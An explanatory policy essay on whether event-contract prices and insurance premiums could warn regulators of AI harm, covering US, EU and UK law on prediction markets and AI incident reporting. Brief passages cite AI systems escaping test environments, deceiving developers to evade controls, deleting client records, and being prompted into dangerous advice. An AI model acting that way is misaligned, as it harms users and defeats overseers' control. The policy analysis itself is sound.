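# Event contracts and insurance prices as early warnings of AI harm for regulators

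## What the proposal claims and what a warning must do

One proposal for governing artificial intelligence is for regulators to watch the prices of event contracts and insurance. A rise in these prices would be a sign that harm from AI systems had become more likely, before regulators learned this any other way. An event contract pays a fixed sum, usually one dollar, if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. People trade these contracts on exchanges called prediction markets and read the price as a probability, so a price of 4 cents on a one-dollar contract implies about a 4% chance. An insurance premium is a less direct measure, but it includes the insurer's estimate of the claims it will have to pay.

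Suppose an exchange lists a contract that pays $1 if a serious AI incident happens before the end of the quarter. The price rises from 4 cents to 15 cents in one week. That month, several insurers also raise the premiums they charge companies to cover losses from AI. Nobody has reported an incident. An official at the agency responsible for AI safety sees both increases and must decide what to conclude from them.

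The official could explain these prices in several ways. Someone may have inside information. For example, an engineer may have watched a model get out of its test environment and told a friend, who then bought contracts. A single trader can also move the price of a contract that few people trade. The exchange may have clarified the contract's wording so that smaller mishaps now count. The insurers may be charging more to make up for a bad year in another line of business. Or the traders and insurers may all have read the same alarming article, in which case the official has only one signal. Even if the 15% probability is right, the quarter will most likely end without an incident.

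The argument for reading a contract's price as a probability is that traders can profit when the two differ. A trader who thinks the true chance is 15% expects to make 11 cents on every $1 contract she buys at 4 cents, ignoring fees and the cost of tying up money until the contract pays. She keeps buying, which pushes the price up until she no longer expects a profit. An insurance premium is tied less directly to the risk because it covers expenses, a charge for uncertainty and capital, and profit as well as expected claims, and any of these can change independently.

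### Three kinds of harm

The price of an event contract can't be interpreted without knowing which events the contract counts. An AI incident is broadly defined as an event in which the development or use of an AI system causes harm or comes close to doing so. European law attaches duties to a narrower class, the "serious incident". In its draft guidance, the European Commission (2025) lists the harms that make an incident serious: death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Even this class ranges from one badly injured patient to a failed power grid. If a contract pays a dollar when the event occurs, one on "any serious incident in the EU this quarter" could reasonably trade near a dollar, and one on the failed grid near zero.

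It helps to separate three kinds of harm.

Some AI harms are small, frequent losses, such as when a company's chatbot promises refunds the company does not owe or a coding agent deletes a client's records. Each costs somebody money, few make the news, and there are enough of them for an insurer to count.

Rare large incidents include a death, a long hospital outage or a cyberattack that stops a large firm from doing business. Most of the incidents on the Commission's list are of this kind. Few such incidents have been recorded, so insurers and traders have to rely heavily on judgement to estimate how often they happen.

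Catastrophe needs a defined threshold, such as the one in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53. The law covers "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its threshold is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage, not counting falls in share prices. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft with no meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user.

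Evidence about one kind of harm is often poor evidence about another. Claims for chatbot errors will grow as more companies use chatbots, even if each chatbot becomes safer and the chance of a catastrophe does not change. An official who takes higher premiums for everyday AI cover as a sign of approaching catastrophe has probably misread them. There is also no series of past AI catastrophes against which to check any price.

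### From a forecast to a warning

A forecast gives a probability, and it is good if the events to which it assigns 15% happen about 15% of the time. A warning, by contrast, has to prompt somebody to act. To judge a warning, we need to know how much sooner the regulator learns of a danger than it otherwise would (its lead time), how many real dangers it catches (its hits), how often it sounds when there is no danger (its false alarms), and whether anyone can do anything useful in response.

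A price can be an accurate forecast and still be useless as a warning. If an incident happens in one year out of twelve, without pattern, a contract that trades at 8 cents every year is an excellent forecast, but its price never moves and so can't warn anyone. A price that jumps to 95 cents an hour after the evening news reports the incident is also accurate, but too late to be useful. Lead time is measured to the moment when the regulator would otherwise have learned of the danger, which may be before the accident. A price that rises a week before an accident gives no lead time if the company told the regulator about the fault ten days before the accident.

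False alarms are where intuition tends to fail. Say that a severe incident has a 2% chance of happening in any quarter. The regulator turns the price into an alarm by choosing a level above which it will respond. The alarm catches 70% of the incidents, and it sounds falsely in 10% of the quiet quarters. That sounds like a decent instrument. Now run it for 1,000 quarters. There are 20 incidents, of which the alarm catches 14. There are 980 quiet quarters, and it sounds in 98 of them. So:

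P(incident given an alarm) = 14 / (14 + 98) = 0.125

Only one alarm in eight is right.

Most alarms are false because the event is rare, and making the alarm more sensitive hardly helps. Even if it caught every incident, only about one alarm in six would be right. Cutting false alarms from 10% of quiet quarters to 1% helps far more, making almost three alarms in five right. For a rarer harm, such as a catastrophe with a 0.1% chance per quarter, the original alarm would be right only about once in 140 times.

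An alarm that is right one time in eight can still be useful, because it raises the official's estimate from 2% to 12.5%, while a quarter without an alarm lowers it to about 0.7%. On these figures, a response is worth making if it costs less than one eighth of the harm it would prevent. A letter asking a company for its recent test results easily meets that standard, but an order to withdraw a model that thousands of businesses rely on may not. A contract priced at 15 cents puts her in much the same position, because even if the price is perfectly accurate, no incident follows about 17 times in 20.

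The official also cannot easily find out how good her alarm is. Over ten years, or forty quarters, she should expect four or five alarms, about four of them false, and there is a 45% chance that no incident occurs at all. The 70% and 10% figures are assumptions in a worked example. No regulator could establish them from its own experience with rare events, so the evidence for them would have to come from elsewhere, such as the record of similar prices on other subjects.

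### What regulators already receive

A price gives a regulator early warning only if it moves before the regulator learns of the problem some other way, and AI regulators now know more than they did. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires companies that train frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which gave the state's RAISE Act its present form, imposes a similar duty with a shorter deadline. The governor signed it on March 27, 2026, according to a law-firm note, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). In the EU, *Article 73* of the AI Act imposes a reporting duty for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that employers use in hiring. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice for the most advanced general-purpose models, sets reporting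 deadlines for the companies that sign it.

| Duty | Who reports to whom | Ordinary deadline | Shorter deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Frontier developers to an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has reason to believe, that an incident has occurred | 24 hours, on the same condition as in California |
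| EU, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems to national authorities | 15 days after awareness | 10 days for a death; 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement of EU law |
| EU, code of practice | Signatories to the European AI Office | 15 days after awareness | 10 days for a death; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 days for critical infrastructure |

Once a developer has recognised an incident, these deadlines limit how much earlier a price can warn regulators. If the developer obeys the law, the price can give warning at most 15 days before the developer's report in California and three days before it in New York. Prices are more promising as warnings before anyone has recognised an incident, and in cases the laws don't cover.

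The two states' incident rules cover less than the word "incident" suggests, and both use the same four triggers. The first is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. The second is loss of control of a model, causing death or bodily injury. The third is theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces) that results in death or bodily injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls, if this happens outside tests meant to provoke such behaviour and shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Only the deception trigger can apply before anybody has been harmed. If a thief has copied a model's weights but not yet used them, neither state's incident rule applies. The EU code does better on this point because it treats the copying itself as a serious cybersecurity breach that a signatory must report within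 five days.

Europe's incident reporting also has a gap. Article 73 has applied since August 2026. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the Act's list of delayed provisions, which includes the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk but not the chapter that contains Article 73. An amending law known as the AI Omnibus moved those rules to December 2027 for uses such as employment and law enforcement, and to August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). Probably few companies will owe an Article 73 report before then. Once reporting begins, a company that builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model will generally report to the AI Office instead of a national authority, under the Omnibus text on EUR-Lex, the EU's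 database of law.

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Providers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", as Mishcon de Reya quotes the Act. The experts who led the drafting of the code assumed that these duties would apply to only 5 to 15 providers.

The European Commission gives early detection of risks as an aim of incident reporting under Article 73, and Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft guidance on Article 73* (2025) describes the reporting duties as an early warning system. A report can warn of later incidents of the same sort, but it comes after the harm from the first. Near misses would make the best warnings, but the code requires a signatory to provide data on them only where it can reasonably connect them with a serious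 incident. Even then, the signatory may leave the data out of its initial report and include it in its updates, due at least every four weeks, or in its final report, due within 60 days after it has resolved the incident.

Regulators already get some forward-looking information. In California, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. New York will require the same. Companies that sign the EU code must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their models have reached. The estimate may be a probability distribution and may draw on aggregate forecasts. A price on AI harm would therefore compete with company forecasts as well as with accident reports. The companies making these forecasts have the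 best access to the facts, but also the most to lose from an alarming answer. Both states prohibit materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but a company can be too hopeful without lying, so a second opinion from outsiders with money at stake could be useful.

The outsiders would have less information, however. California and New York exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. At most, the public gets an anonymous yearly summary, which California must begin to produce in January 2027 and New York in January 2028. After a company files a report, the official therefore knows something that honest traders do not, and their price will probably lag behind her knowledge for a while. Prices can reflect a danger before she learns of it only when traders or insurers have information that no one was required to send her. That information might concern a theft of model weights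 that has not yet hurt anyone, a model too small for the frontier laws to cover, a run of small losses that shows up first in insurance claims, or a worry inside a company that has not yet become an incident.

### Four premises

The official is right to rely on her 15-cent contract, or on the rise in premiums, only if four things are true of the same price and the same kind of harm. For example, a premium that closely follows chatbot errors does not make a contract on catastrophe reliable if nobody trades that contract.

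1. A lawful price on AI harm can exist. For a contract, this means that the listing rules allow an exchange to offer it, and that some named source can decide whether the event happened. Confidential incident reports cannot easily serve as that source. For insurance, it means that companies sell cover for the harm in question instead of excluding it.

2. The price follows the risk. When harm becomes more likely the price rises, and when the price rises the usual reason is that harm has become more likely, and not that a large trader has arrived or that insurers are short of capital.

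3. The price moves before the regulator would otherwise know. The comparison is with incident reports, company risk assessments, whistleblowers and the newspapers, and the gain has to be long enough for the regulator to do something with it.

4. The price stays informative after the regulator acts on it. Suppose traders learn that the agency steps in whenever the contract reaches 15 cents, and that it usually prevents the incident. The contract will then usually pay nothing, so a trader who sees real danger has less reason to pay 15 cents for it, and the price may never reach the level at which the agency would have acted.

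## Whether US law allows contracts on AI harm

US law allows some contracts on AI harm, though probably not the ones an official would most like to watch. The law's list of forbidden subjects does not include AI. Whether a contract is allowed depends on the event that settles it, which determines who gets paid. The government would almost certainly block a contract that pays when somebody uses AI to shut down a power grid. It would have much less ground to object to a contract that pays when a court orders an AI company to compensate the victims of that attack.

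### How an exchange lists a contract

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal agency that oversees derivatives exchanges, also oversees prediction markets. A company that offers event contracts to the general public must register with the CFTC as an exchange. The first prediction market registered in 2004. In 2025, trading on registered prediction markets exceeded $25 billion, according to the CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), the June proposal that led to the newest rules.

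Since 2000, exchanges have been able to list new contracts without the CFTC's prior approval. In a process called self-certification, an exchange certifies to the CFTC in a filing that the contract complies with the law, and it may open trading on the next business day. An exchange that wants more certainty can still ask for approval first.

In return, the exchange must list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation" and watch trading for attempts to distort the price or interfere with settlement. From January 29, 2027, it must also collect data on traders' identities, according to *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (Tupikova, 2026). If the CFTC's staff doubt a certification, the agency can halt the listing while it checks for false certification or seeks changes to the contract's terms. It can also bring an enforcement case.

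The duty to avoid manipulable contracts is a serious obstacle to contracts on some kinds of AI harm. Traders can't cause a hurricane, but a determined user may be able to get a chatbot to give dangerous advice in an afternoon. A contract that pays if a chatbot gives such advice would give traders a reason to buy it and then prompt the chatbot until it does.

Exchanges have previously offered contracts on bad events, including insured losses and the number of bankruptcies, according to a March 2026 CFTC notice reprinted in *2026 Membership Book FINAL* (2026). A contract on AI incidents could take the same form.

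Congress added a further check in the Dodd-Frank Act, its 2010 financial reform law. The act's "Special Rule" says the CFTC "may determine" that an event contract is contrary to the public interest if it involves terrorism, assassination, war, gaming, or activity that is unlawful under any federal or state law. No registered exchange may list a contract after such a finding. The CFTC can add similar activities to the list only by regulation. Unless it does so for AI, the Special Rule covers a contract on AI harm only if the harm also involves a listed activity, such as a crime or an act of war.

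### Fifteen years of argument over the Special Rule

Most of the difficulty with the statute comes from the words "may" and "involve." In 2011 the CFTC adopted Rule 40.11, which dropped the discretion implied by "may" and banned event contracts on the five activities outright. The law firm Cahill points out that the agency neither defined the activities nor required the public-interest analysis that the statute calls for.

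The CFTC used the rule in 2012 to stop the exchange Nadex from listing contracts on that year's congressional and presidential elections. It treated the contracts as gaming and reasoned that hardly anyone could use them to hedge, that is, to offset a loss the result would cause them. The hedging argument came from an "economic purpose" test that the agency had applied to new contracts before 2000. In its June proposal, the agency called that test controversial and difficult to administer, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CFTC Issues Prediction Market Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on Public Interest Determinations* (2026).

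In 2023 the CFTC blocked the exchange Kalshi from listing contracts on which party would control Congress, and Kalshi sued. The agency argued that trading the contracts was itself a form of gaming, and that it was unlawful in states that forbid betting on elections. In September 2024 Judge Jia Cobb of the federal district court in Washington rejected both arguments. She held that the event itself must involve an activity listed in the statute, and that an election is neither gaming nor unlawful. She did not decide whether the contracts were contrary to the public interest. The CFTC dropped its appeal in May 2025, after the change of administration (Mayer Brown, 2026).

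Under Judge Cobb's reading, an opponent of a contract on AI harm has to show that the harm itself belongs to one of the listed activities. If trading a contract were enough to make it "involve" unlawful activity, an opponent could attack almost any contract on AI harm by citing a broad gambling law. New York's penal law, for example, defines gambling to include staking money on "a future contingent event" that the bettor does not control.

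In 2024, while the Kalshi case was in court, the CFTC proposed to declare whole categories of event contracts contrary to the public interest. It withdrew that proposal in February 2026, issued a very different one in June, and approved a final rule on December 4. The rule takes effect 60 days after publication in the Federal Register, probably in February 2027 at the earliest. Until then, the old version of Rule 40.11 applies.

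The CFTC kept the main parts of its June proposal. It will judge contracts on the five activities case by case instead of banning them all. It also kept the lenient approach to most sports contracts, the new appendix on how it will assess the public interest, and the narrow meaning of "involve" that Gayed (2026) sets out in *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook*. The agency went from proposing blanket bans to rejecting them in about two and a half years, and a later Commission could reverse itself again. That is a problem for anyone who wants to use prices as warnings, because a price needs years of uninterrupted trading before its record means much.

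### How the test works

The CFTC can use the Special Rule to block a contract only if it finds that the contract is an event contract of the kind the rule covers, that it involves a listed activity, and that it is contrary to the public interest. WilmerHale's *10 Takeaways from the CFTC Event Contracts Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) lays out these three conditions in order.

Contracts on AI harm will usually meet the first test of the Special Rule easily, because it covers contracts on events that have an economic consequence and are beyond the parties' control. A blackout or a large court award clearly has an economic consequence. Control is harder to judge when the event is a company's own decision and the company or its staff might trade.

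The answer depends mostly on whether a contract involves a listed activity. It does so only if its settlement depends on an occurrence, the extent of an occurrence, or a contingency in that activity. A connection with the subject is not enough. The CFTC's proposal contrasts a murder with a fraud conviction. A contract that pays when a murder takes place settles on an unlawful act, while one that pays when a court convicts a defendant of fraud settles on the verdict, and reaching a verdict is lawful. Traders Union's *CFTC proposes rule framework for prediction markets* describes a similar pair on terrorism. A contract on whether the Islamic State kills more than ten civilians in an armed attack in Baghdad involves terrorism, while one on whether the US government improves screening at certain airports does not.

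Another of the proposal's examples, a politically motivated cyberattack on New York's power grid, comes very close to AI harm and falls under terrorism. An exchange might try to avoid the problem with neutral wording, such as a contract that pays if a million New Yorkers lose power for a day, whether because of a storm or an act of terrorism. The test is ambiguous here. The contract's terms require only a blackout, which is not a listed activity, but if terrorists caused the blackout, their attack would have determined who got paid. The more likely terrorism is to be the cause, the less an exchange should count on a reading based only on the contract's terms.

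If a contract involves a listed activity, the CFTC weighs five factors together: the contract's value for hedging and price discovery, risks to settlement integrity, the danger of manipulation or market disruption, possible misuse of confidential information, and the strain on the exchange's compliance systems (EconoTimes, *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts*, 2026).

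For AI harm, some of these factors favor allowing the contracts and others weigh against it. The case for using them as an early warning rests on the value of the information they provide. But much of the relevant information is held by a few AI companies or contained in confidential reports to the state, so the people who could make the price most informative are often people who should not be trading. Settlement is also difficult, because somebody has to decide whether AI caused the harm or was merely in use at the time.

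The CFTC expects to find that contracts that settle directly on terrorism, assassination or war are contrary to the public interest in the "overwhelming majority" of cases. It could still allow an exception, but an exchange would be unwise to develop a product that depends on one.

The CFTC must begin the review within 10 days of the contract's listing and give the exchange its concerns in writing by day 15. The exchange may respond with changes or safeguards by day 30. The agency's Director of Market Oversight may send the Commission a recommendation by day 60, the exchange may respond to it by day 70, and the Commission may issue a final order by day 90. If the Commission issues no order, the contract may stay on the market. The exchange can request or agree to an extension.

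KPMG (2026), commenting on the proposal, noted that a contract could trade before the CFTC determined that it was contrary to the public interest. A contract on "an AI incident this quarter" might even open and settle before the review ended, unless the exchange suspended trading. But contracts that the CFTC may later prohibit are a poor basis for a warning system, because officials need a price they can watch quarter after quarter and traders will be slow to put money into them.

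### Five invented contracts

The five contracts below are invented, and the assessments are analysis: neither the CFTC nor a court has ruled on any of them.

| Contract | Does a listed activity settle it? | Main obstacle | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's yearly summary records at least five critical safety incidents | No | Officials know the number first | Listable |
| A US court enters a judgment of at least $10 million against a named AI developer for a personal injury | No | Securities law | Listable under the Special Rule, but perhaps not on a CFTC exchange |
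| Attackers using AI cut off power to 100,000 US customers | Yes: unlawful activity, and possibly terrorism or war | The public-interest finding | Almost certainly not listable |
| At least ten people die in a year in deaths attributed to a chatbot | Sometimes | No reliable source for settlement | Doubtful |
| A named developer withdraws its newest model for safety reasons within 90 days of release | No | A few insiders control the outcome | Probably listable with strict trading bans |

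A contract on **the count of incident reports** is the easiest to defend, because a developer that files a report is obeying the law, even if the incident was a theft. The contract would settle on an official publication, much as existing contracts settle on government statistics. Its wording would need care, because California's anonymous summary might not give a usable total. The exchange would also have to bar state employees and the developers' staff from trading. The contract's main weakness is that it would give state officials little warning, since traders would be forecasting a number that the state government already had.

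A contract on a **court judgment** resembles the one on a fraud conviction in the CFTC's proposal. It settles on the court's decision, even if the conduct that led to the lawsuit was unlawful, and court records are a good settlement source. But its price would depend as much on litigation as on harm. Cases take years, so a judgment in 2029 might concern a chatbot that nobody has used since 2026. A developer could also reach a private settlement with the injured person, and the contract would then pay nothing even though the harm was real.

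A contract that names one developer raises a further problem because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), rather than the CFTC, may regulate it. Under federal securities law, a swap can be a "security-based swap" if it depends on an event that relates to a single issuer of securities and directly affects that company's finances. A large judgment against a named developer could well meet this definition, even if the developer had no publicly traded shares, because private companies issue securities too. The general public may trade security-based swaps only on a national securities exchange and only after registration with the SEC, so an exchange registered only with the CFTC could not certify such a contract and open trading the next day. A contract on a judgment against any AI developer would be safer, although securities law can also cover contracts on a small group of companies.

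**The grid attack** contract has the clearest connection to catastrophic AI risk and the worst prospects. A cyberattack on a grid is a crime. If the motive is political, it looks like the CFTC's own example of terrorism, and if a hostile state is responsible, it may count as an act of war. An exchange could point out how valuable a warning would be, since information value is among the factors. But the contract would reward anyone who knew of the attack in advance, including the attackers. The CFTC would probably not need the full 90 days to reject it.

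The contract would be more likely to be lawful if it were reworded to pay on any blackout of 100,000 customers, but it would then be useless as a signal about AI. Storms in the US cut power to that many customers several times a year, so the price would follow the weather forecast. A rise in the danger from AI-enabled attacks would move the price far too little to notice.

Contracts on chatbot deaths are harder to classify, because death is not a listed activity and the classification depends on how people die. Suicide is not unlawful in the way that murder is, but many states make it a crime to assist one, and a user who kills somebody after conversations with a chatbot has plainly committed a crime. The contract might therefore involve unlawful activity for some deaths but not others. An exchange could exclude criminal deaths, but it would then have to wait for prosecutors and juries to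 decide which deaths were criminal.

Even if the exchange gets past this point, it still needs somebody to attribute the deaths to AI. A medical examiner records the cause and manner of death, but ordinarily not the part software played. Newspaper reports and lawsuits do contain such claims, but they are allegations, and a trader could encourage a lawsuit or supply a newspaper with a story. Listing the contract would therefore probably violate the exchange's duty to avoid manipulable contracts, whatever the CFTC decides under the Special Rule.

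**The withdrawal of a model** is the most interesting of the five for an official who wants early warning. A developer may withdraw a model after finding a danger but before anyone is hurt, whereas a judgment or a count of deaths comes only after the harm. Withdrawing a product is also lawful, so the contract falls outside the Special Rule.

A contract on whether a developer will withdraw a model is open to abuse, because a handful of executives make the decision and a somewhat larger group of employees can see it coming. The CFTC's treatment of sports contracts suggests how it would view this. Sieroty (2026), in *Kalshi attorney argues CFTC final rule makes Ninth Circuit ruling moot*, quotes a letter from Kalshi's lawyer on the final rule. According to the lawyer, the CFTC accepts many contracts on the results of professional games but opposes contracts on injuries, officiating and discrete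 actions by specific participants. One person can bring about those outcomes or learn of them early. The guidance formally concerns gaming, but the same worry would arise under the duty to avoid manipulable contracts. An exchange would have to bar the developer, its staff and probably its contractors from trading. It would also need a rule for deciding why a model was withdrawn, since developers often retire models for commercial reasons. If the withdrawal would directly affect the developer's finances, the securities problem applies here too.

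In all five contracts, settling on a document or decision only indirectly tied to the harm makes the contract more acceptable but makes its price a less direct signal of danger. The document usually appears after the harm and also depends on other things, such as lawyers' tactics and companies' reporting habits. The price may still move early, because traders try to anticipate the document, but the official then has to infer the danger from a forecast of the document.

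The trade-off is harshest for the kind of catastrophe that California's SB 53 defines. A contract on a catastrophe in which a model helped somebody with a biological weapon, for example, would clearly involve unlawful activity, and often terrorism or war. Congress probably did not consider in 2010 whether a catastrophe that a model causes by acting alone would also involve unlawful activity. Criminal law generally requires a guilty state of mind, so if a model breaks into a hospital's network and no human intended it, the intrusion may not be a crime. The California legislature addressed this problem in SB 53 for offences such as murder and theft by covering conduct that would be a crime if a human had done it, but the Special Rule has no such wording.

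An exchange could therefore argue that a contract on harm from a model that has escaped its developer's control involves no unlawful activity. The argument is plausible but far from certain to succeed. The Special Rule refers to "activity that is unlawful", not only to crimes, and a developer whose negligence let the model escape may have broken a civil or safety law. The CFTC could also decide that autonomous AI attacks are similar enough to terrorism or crime to add them to the list by regulation. Even if the exchange won, someone would have to establish after a disaster that no human had directed the model, which could delay payment to traders for years.

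### Whether a state can forbid the contract anyway

Federal approval may not be enough, because several states regard event contracts as gambling and have tried to stop them. The exchanges reply that federal commodities law overrides state gambling law for contracts traded on a registered exchange. The dispute has so far mostly been about sports contracts. It depends on whether event contracts are "swaps", a class of derivatives over which Congress gave the CFTC exclusive jurisdiction. The statutory definition includes a contract whose payment depends on an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence".

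Federal appeals courts disagree. The Third Circuit sided with Kalshi in a 2026 case against New Jersey's gambling regulator. In passages that the CFTC quotes with approval, the judges wrote that Congress had wanted to "do away with the patchwork of state regulations" and had given the agency exclusive authority over event contracts. That reasoning isn't specific to sports, so if it prevails, it should also protect a properly listed contract on AI harm.

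The Ninth Circuit, which covers Nevada and California, ruled against Kalshi twice in 2026. In the Nevada case, it held that Kalshi's sports contracts are sports wagers, not swaps, which left the company without an injunction against the state's gambling rules. It sent the question of election contracts back to the lower court. In September, in a case about tribal lands in California, it held that two tribes were likely to succeed in claiming that Kalshi's sports contracts violated the federal law on tribal gaming.

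The Nevada panel relied heavily on the 2011 version of Rule 40.11, which it read as a complete ban on gaming contracts. It said its holding on the rule would apply until the CFTC amended the rule as proposed. Kalshi's lawyer, William Havemann, has since told the court that the December rule makes the point moot. He has asked the judges to delay putting their decision into effect while Kalshi seeks Supreme Court review. Kalshi had not filed its petition as of December 6, according to Sieroty. An amended rule may remove one basis for the Nevada decision, but it does not by itself make a sports wager a swap.

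The Ninth Circuit's reasoning applies only partly to contracts on AI harm. A contract on a court judgment or on incident reports is not a sports wager, and a tribal gaming law has little to do with it. The CFTC's new definition of gaming does not cover AI accidents, because it is limited to recreation or entertainment under established rules, with outcomes that depend on luck, skill or athletic ability. The contract's economic purpose is also easier to explain than that of a bet on a basketball game, since a hospital that relies on AI, or its insurer, has an obvious financial interest in whether such systems fail.

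However, the panel's reading of the old Rule 40.11 as a categorical ban would also apply to the other activities on the list. Until the new rule takes effect, an exchange in the Ninth Circuit's states that wanted to list a contract on an AI-enabled crime would face that reading in addition to other obstacles. The reading would not affect contracts on the count of reports or the court judgment, because those should not involve a listed activity.

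The CFTC is trying to settle the matter by regulation. In October 2026 it excluded licensed sportsbooks' bets from the definition of a swap and proposed to write event contracts into it (Tupikova 2026, *CFTC Carves Licensed Sportsbooks Out of the Swap Definition*). Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority* describes the proposal as a move to put contracts on sports, politics and culture beyond the reach of the states. But courts do not have to accept an agency's view of its own jurisdiction. If the Supreme Court held only that bets on games are not swaps, contracts on AI harm would probably be unaffected. If it read the definition of a swap so narrowly that it excluded most event contracts, an exchange would have to deal with 50 sets of gambling laws, including New York's broad one.

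Even a narrow ruling against sports contracts could hurt AI contracts indirectly. Sports made up 58% of trading on Kalshi in November 2026, according to the analyst's figures that Sieroty reports, although that was down from 91% at the start of the year. A contract on incident reports will not attract many customers by itself. It needs an exchange that already has traders, staff to watch for manipulation and money for lawyers, and sports betting currently pays for much of that.

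## How other countries treat event contracts

Unlike the CFTC, regulators in most other countries start by asking whether an event contract is a financial instrument or a bet. The answer is often unclear because gambling, insurance and financial instruments all make payment depend on an uncertain event (Oxford Law Blogs, 2026).

An event contract that counts as a financial instrument is usually a **binary option**, a derivative that pays either a fixed amount or nothing. A firm needs a financial licence to sell one, and a financial supervisor can see records of the trades. Many countries forbid firms to sell binary options to retail customers but allow sales to professional clients such as banks and funds.

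If the contract is a **bet**, the public may trade it only through an operator with a gambling licence, and some countries offer no licence for bets of this kind. The records stay with the operator and the gambling authority, whose job is to prevent cheating, money laundering and addiction.

An official who wants an early warning can usually see the price, because exchanges publish it. She needs legal access to the trading records to find out who traded, when and how much. Those records could show her whether a jump from 4 cents to 15 cents came from one account or fifty.

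| Place | Could somebody lawfully offer a contract on an AI incident? | Could an AI regulator get the trading data? |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Perhaps to professional clients; to the public only where national gambling law allows it | Seldom directly |
| Great Britain | Yes in principle, with a betting licence | Only through the Gambling Commission |
| Canada | Possibly, if it runs for at least 30 days | Only through a provincial agency |
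| Australia | Doubtful for the public | Only through a financial or gambling regulator |
| Singapore | Not in practice | There would be no domestic market to supply any |

### The European Union

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's financial markets regulator, set out its position on event contracts on July 3, 2026, in *On the application of the national product intervention measures on binary options*. ESMA says an event contract is a financial instrument only if its question relates to something on a list in MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services. The list includes securities, currencies, interest rates, commodities, the weather and official economic statistics.

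A contract that meets this test falls under the bans on selling binary options to retail clients. ESMA introduced a temporary ban in 2018, and every member state now has a permanent one. A platform can't avoid the ban by renaming the product or paying interest on traders' money. Even a platform that deals only with professional clients needs authorisation as an investment firm.

It is unclear whether a contract on AI harm meets the test. A contract on an AI developer's share price clearly does, but one on whether the developer will withdraw a model does not obviously fit any category on the list. A contract on the number of serious incidents is borderline. MiFID II's list ends with a general category for other "indices and measures", and its implementing rules mention measures based on actuarial statistics. An exchange could argue that this category covers an official count of people injured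 by AI systems.

ESMA said that event contracts with a binary outcome and payout are "likely to be derivatives that are financial instruments". It added that a contract may count as a bet under national law, and that a contract in the form of a crypto token may fall under MiCA, the EU's law on crypto-assets, if it is not a financial instrument. ESMA did not say where the line between finance and gambling falls, as the legal blog Fintech and Digital Assets points out. The European Commission has asked whether blockchain-based prediction markets belong under MiCA or MiFID, according to Linklaters' *MiCA review asks whether EU's crypto regime is fit for the future*. That consultation closed on September 30, after a one-month extension reported in Regulation Tomorrow's *Commission extends deadline for responding to its MiCA review consultation* (2026).

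The classification also affects how large a market could become. The law firm Matheson says in *Prediction markets, event contracts and EU rules* that nobody can tell how fast these businesses can expand across the EU without first classifying the product. An investment firm authorised in one member state can serve professional clients in all of them. A gambling licence generally covers one country, so a platform that treats its contracts as bets would need one in each. Many authorities are also hostile. According to BeInCrypto's *Netherlands bans Polymarket, threatens fine*, for example, the Dutch regulator regards prediction markets as gambling whatever the platform calls them, and Dutch law forbids even licensed operators from offering election bets.

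In June 2026 the gambling regulators of eight EU countries and Switzerland issued a joint warning about prediction market platforms. Gespa's *During the 2026 FIFA World Cup* (2026), the Swiss regulator's announcement, lists weak protection for minors and a lack of measures against manipulation, insider trading and money laundering among the regulators' concerns. Spain had already temporarily blocked both Kalshi and Polymarket in May while it investigated them, according to Gaming Intelligence's *The nine regulators promise to act against prediction market platforms*. It blocked Kalshi even though the company is registered with the CFTC.

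Access to trading data would be difficult even if a European exchange listed the contract. EU law requires firms to report derivatives trades, but the authorities that may see the reports are mainly financial and energy supervisors, and the AI Office is not among them. One exception is high-risk AI systems that banks and insurers use in their financial services. The AI Act generally makes the financial supervisor the AI regulator for these systems, so a single agency could both see the trades and oversee the AI system. ESMA's September risk report, *TRV Risk Monitor* (2026), covers both subjects, with one chapter on prediction markets and another on frontier AI and systemic cyber risks.

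### Great Britain and Gibraltar

Britain is more promising because it already has a licence for this kind of business. Brad Enright, the Gambling Commission's director of strategy, compares prediction markets to betting exchanges, which have operated in Britain since 2000 and let customers bet against each other instead of against a bookmaker. He writes in *Prediction markets* (2026) that a platform would apparently need the same "betting intermediary" licence as these exchanges and could not classify its products as something other than gambling. A minister told Parliament the same in March (Parallel Parliament, *Gambling*, 2026).

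Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates binary options on financial assets such as shares and interest rates, according to Taylor Wessing's *Prediction markets* (2026). The FCA has banned their sale to retail customers since 2019. Contracts on non-financial events belong under gambling law, according to the FCA report that Katten's *Predictable* describes. A British contract on AI incidents would therefore probably be a bet, so the public could trade it. In the EU, only professionals could trade a contract that regulators classed as a financial instrument.

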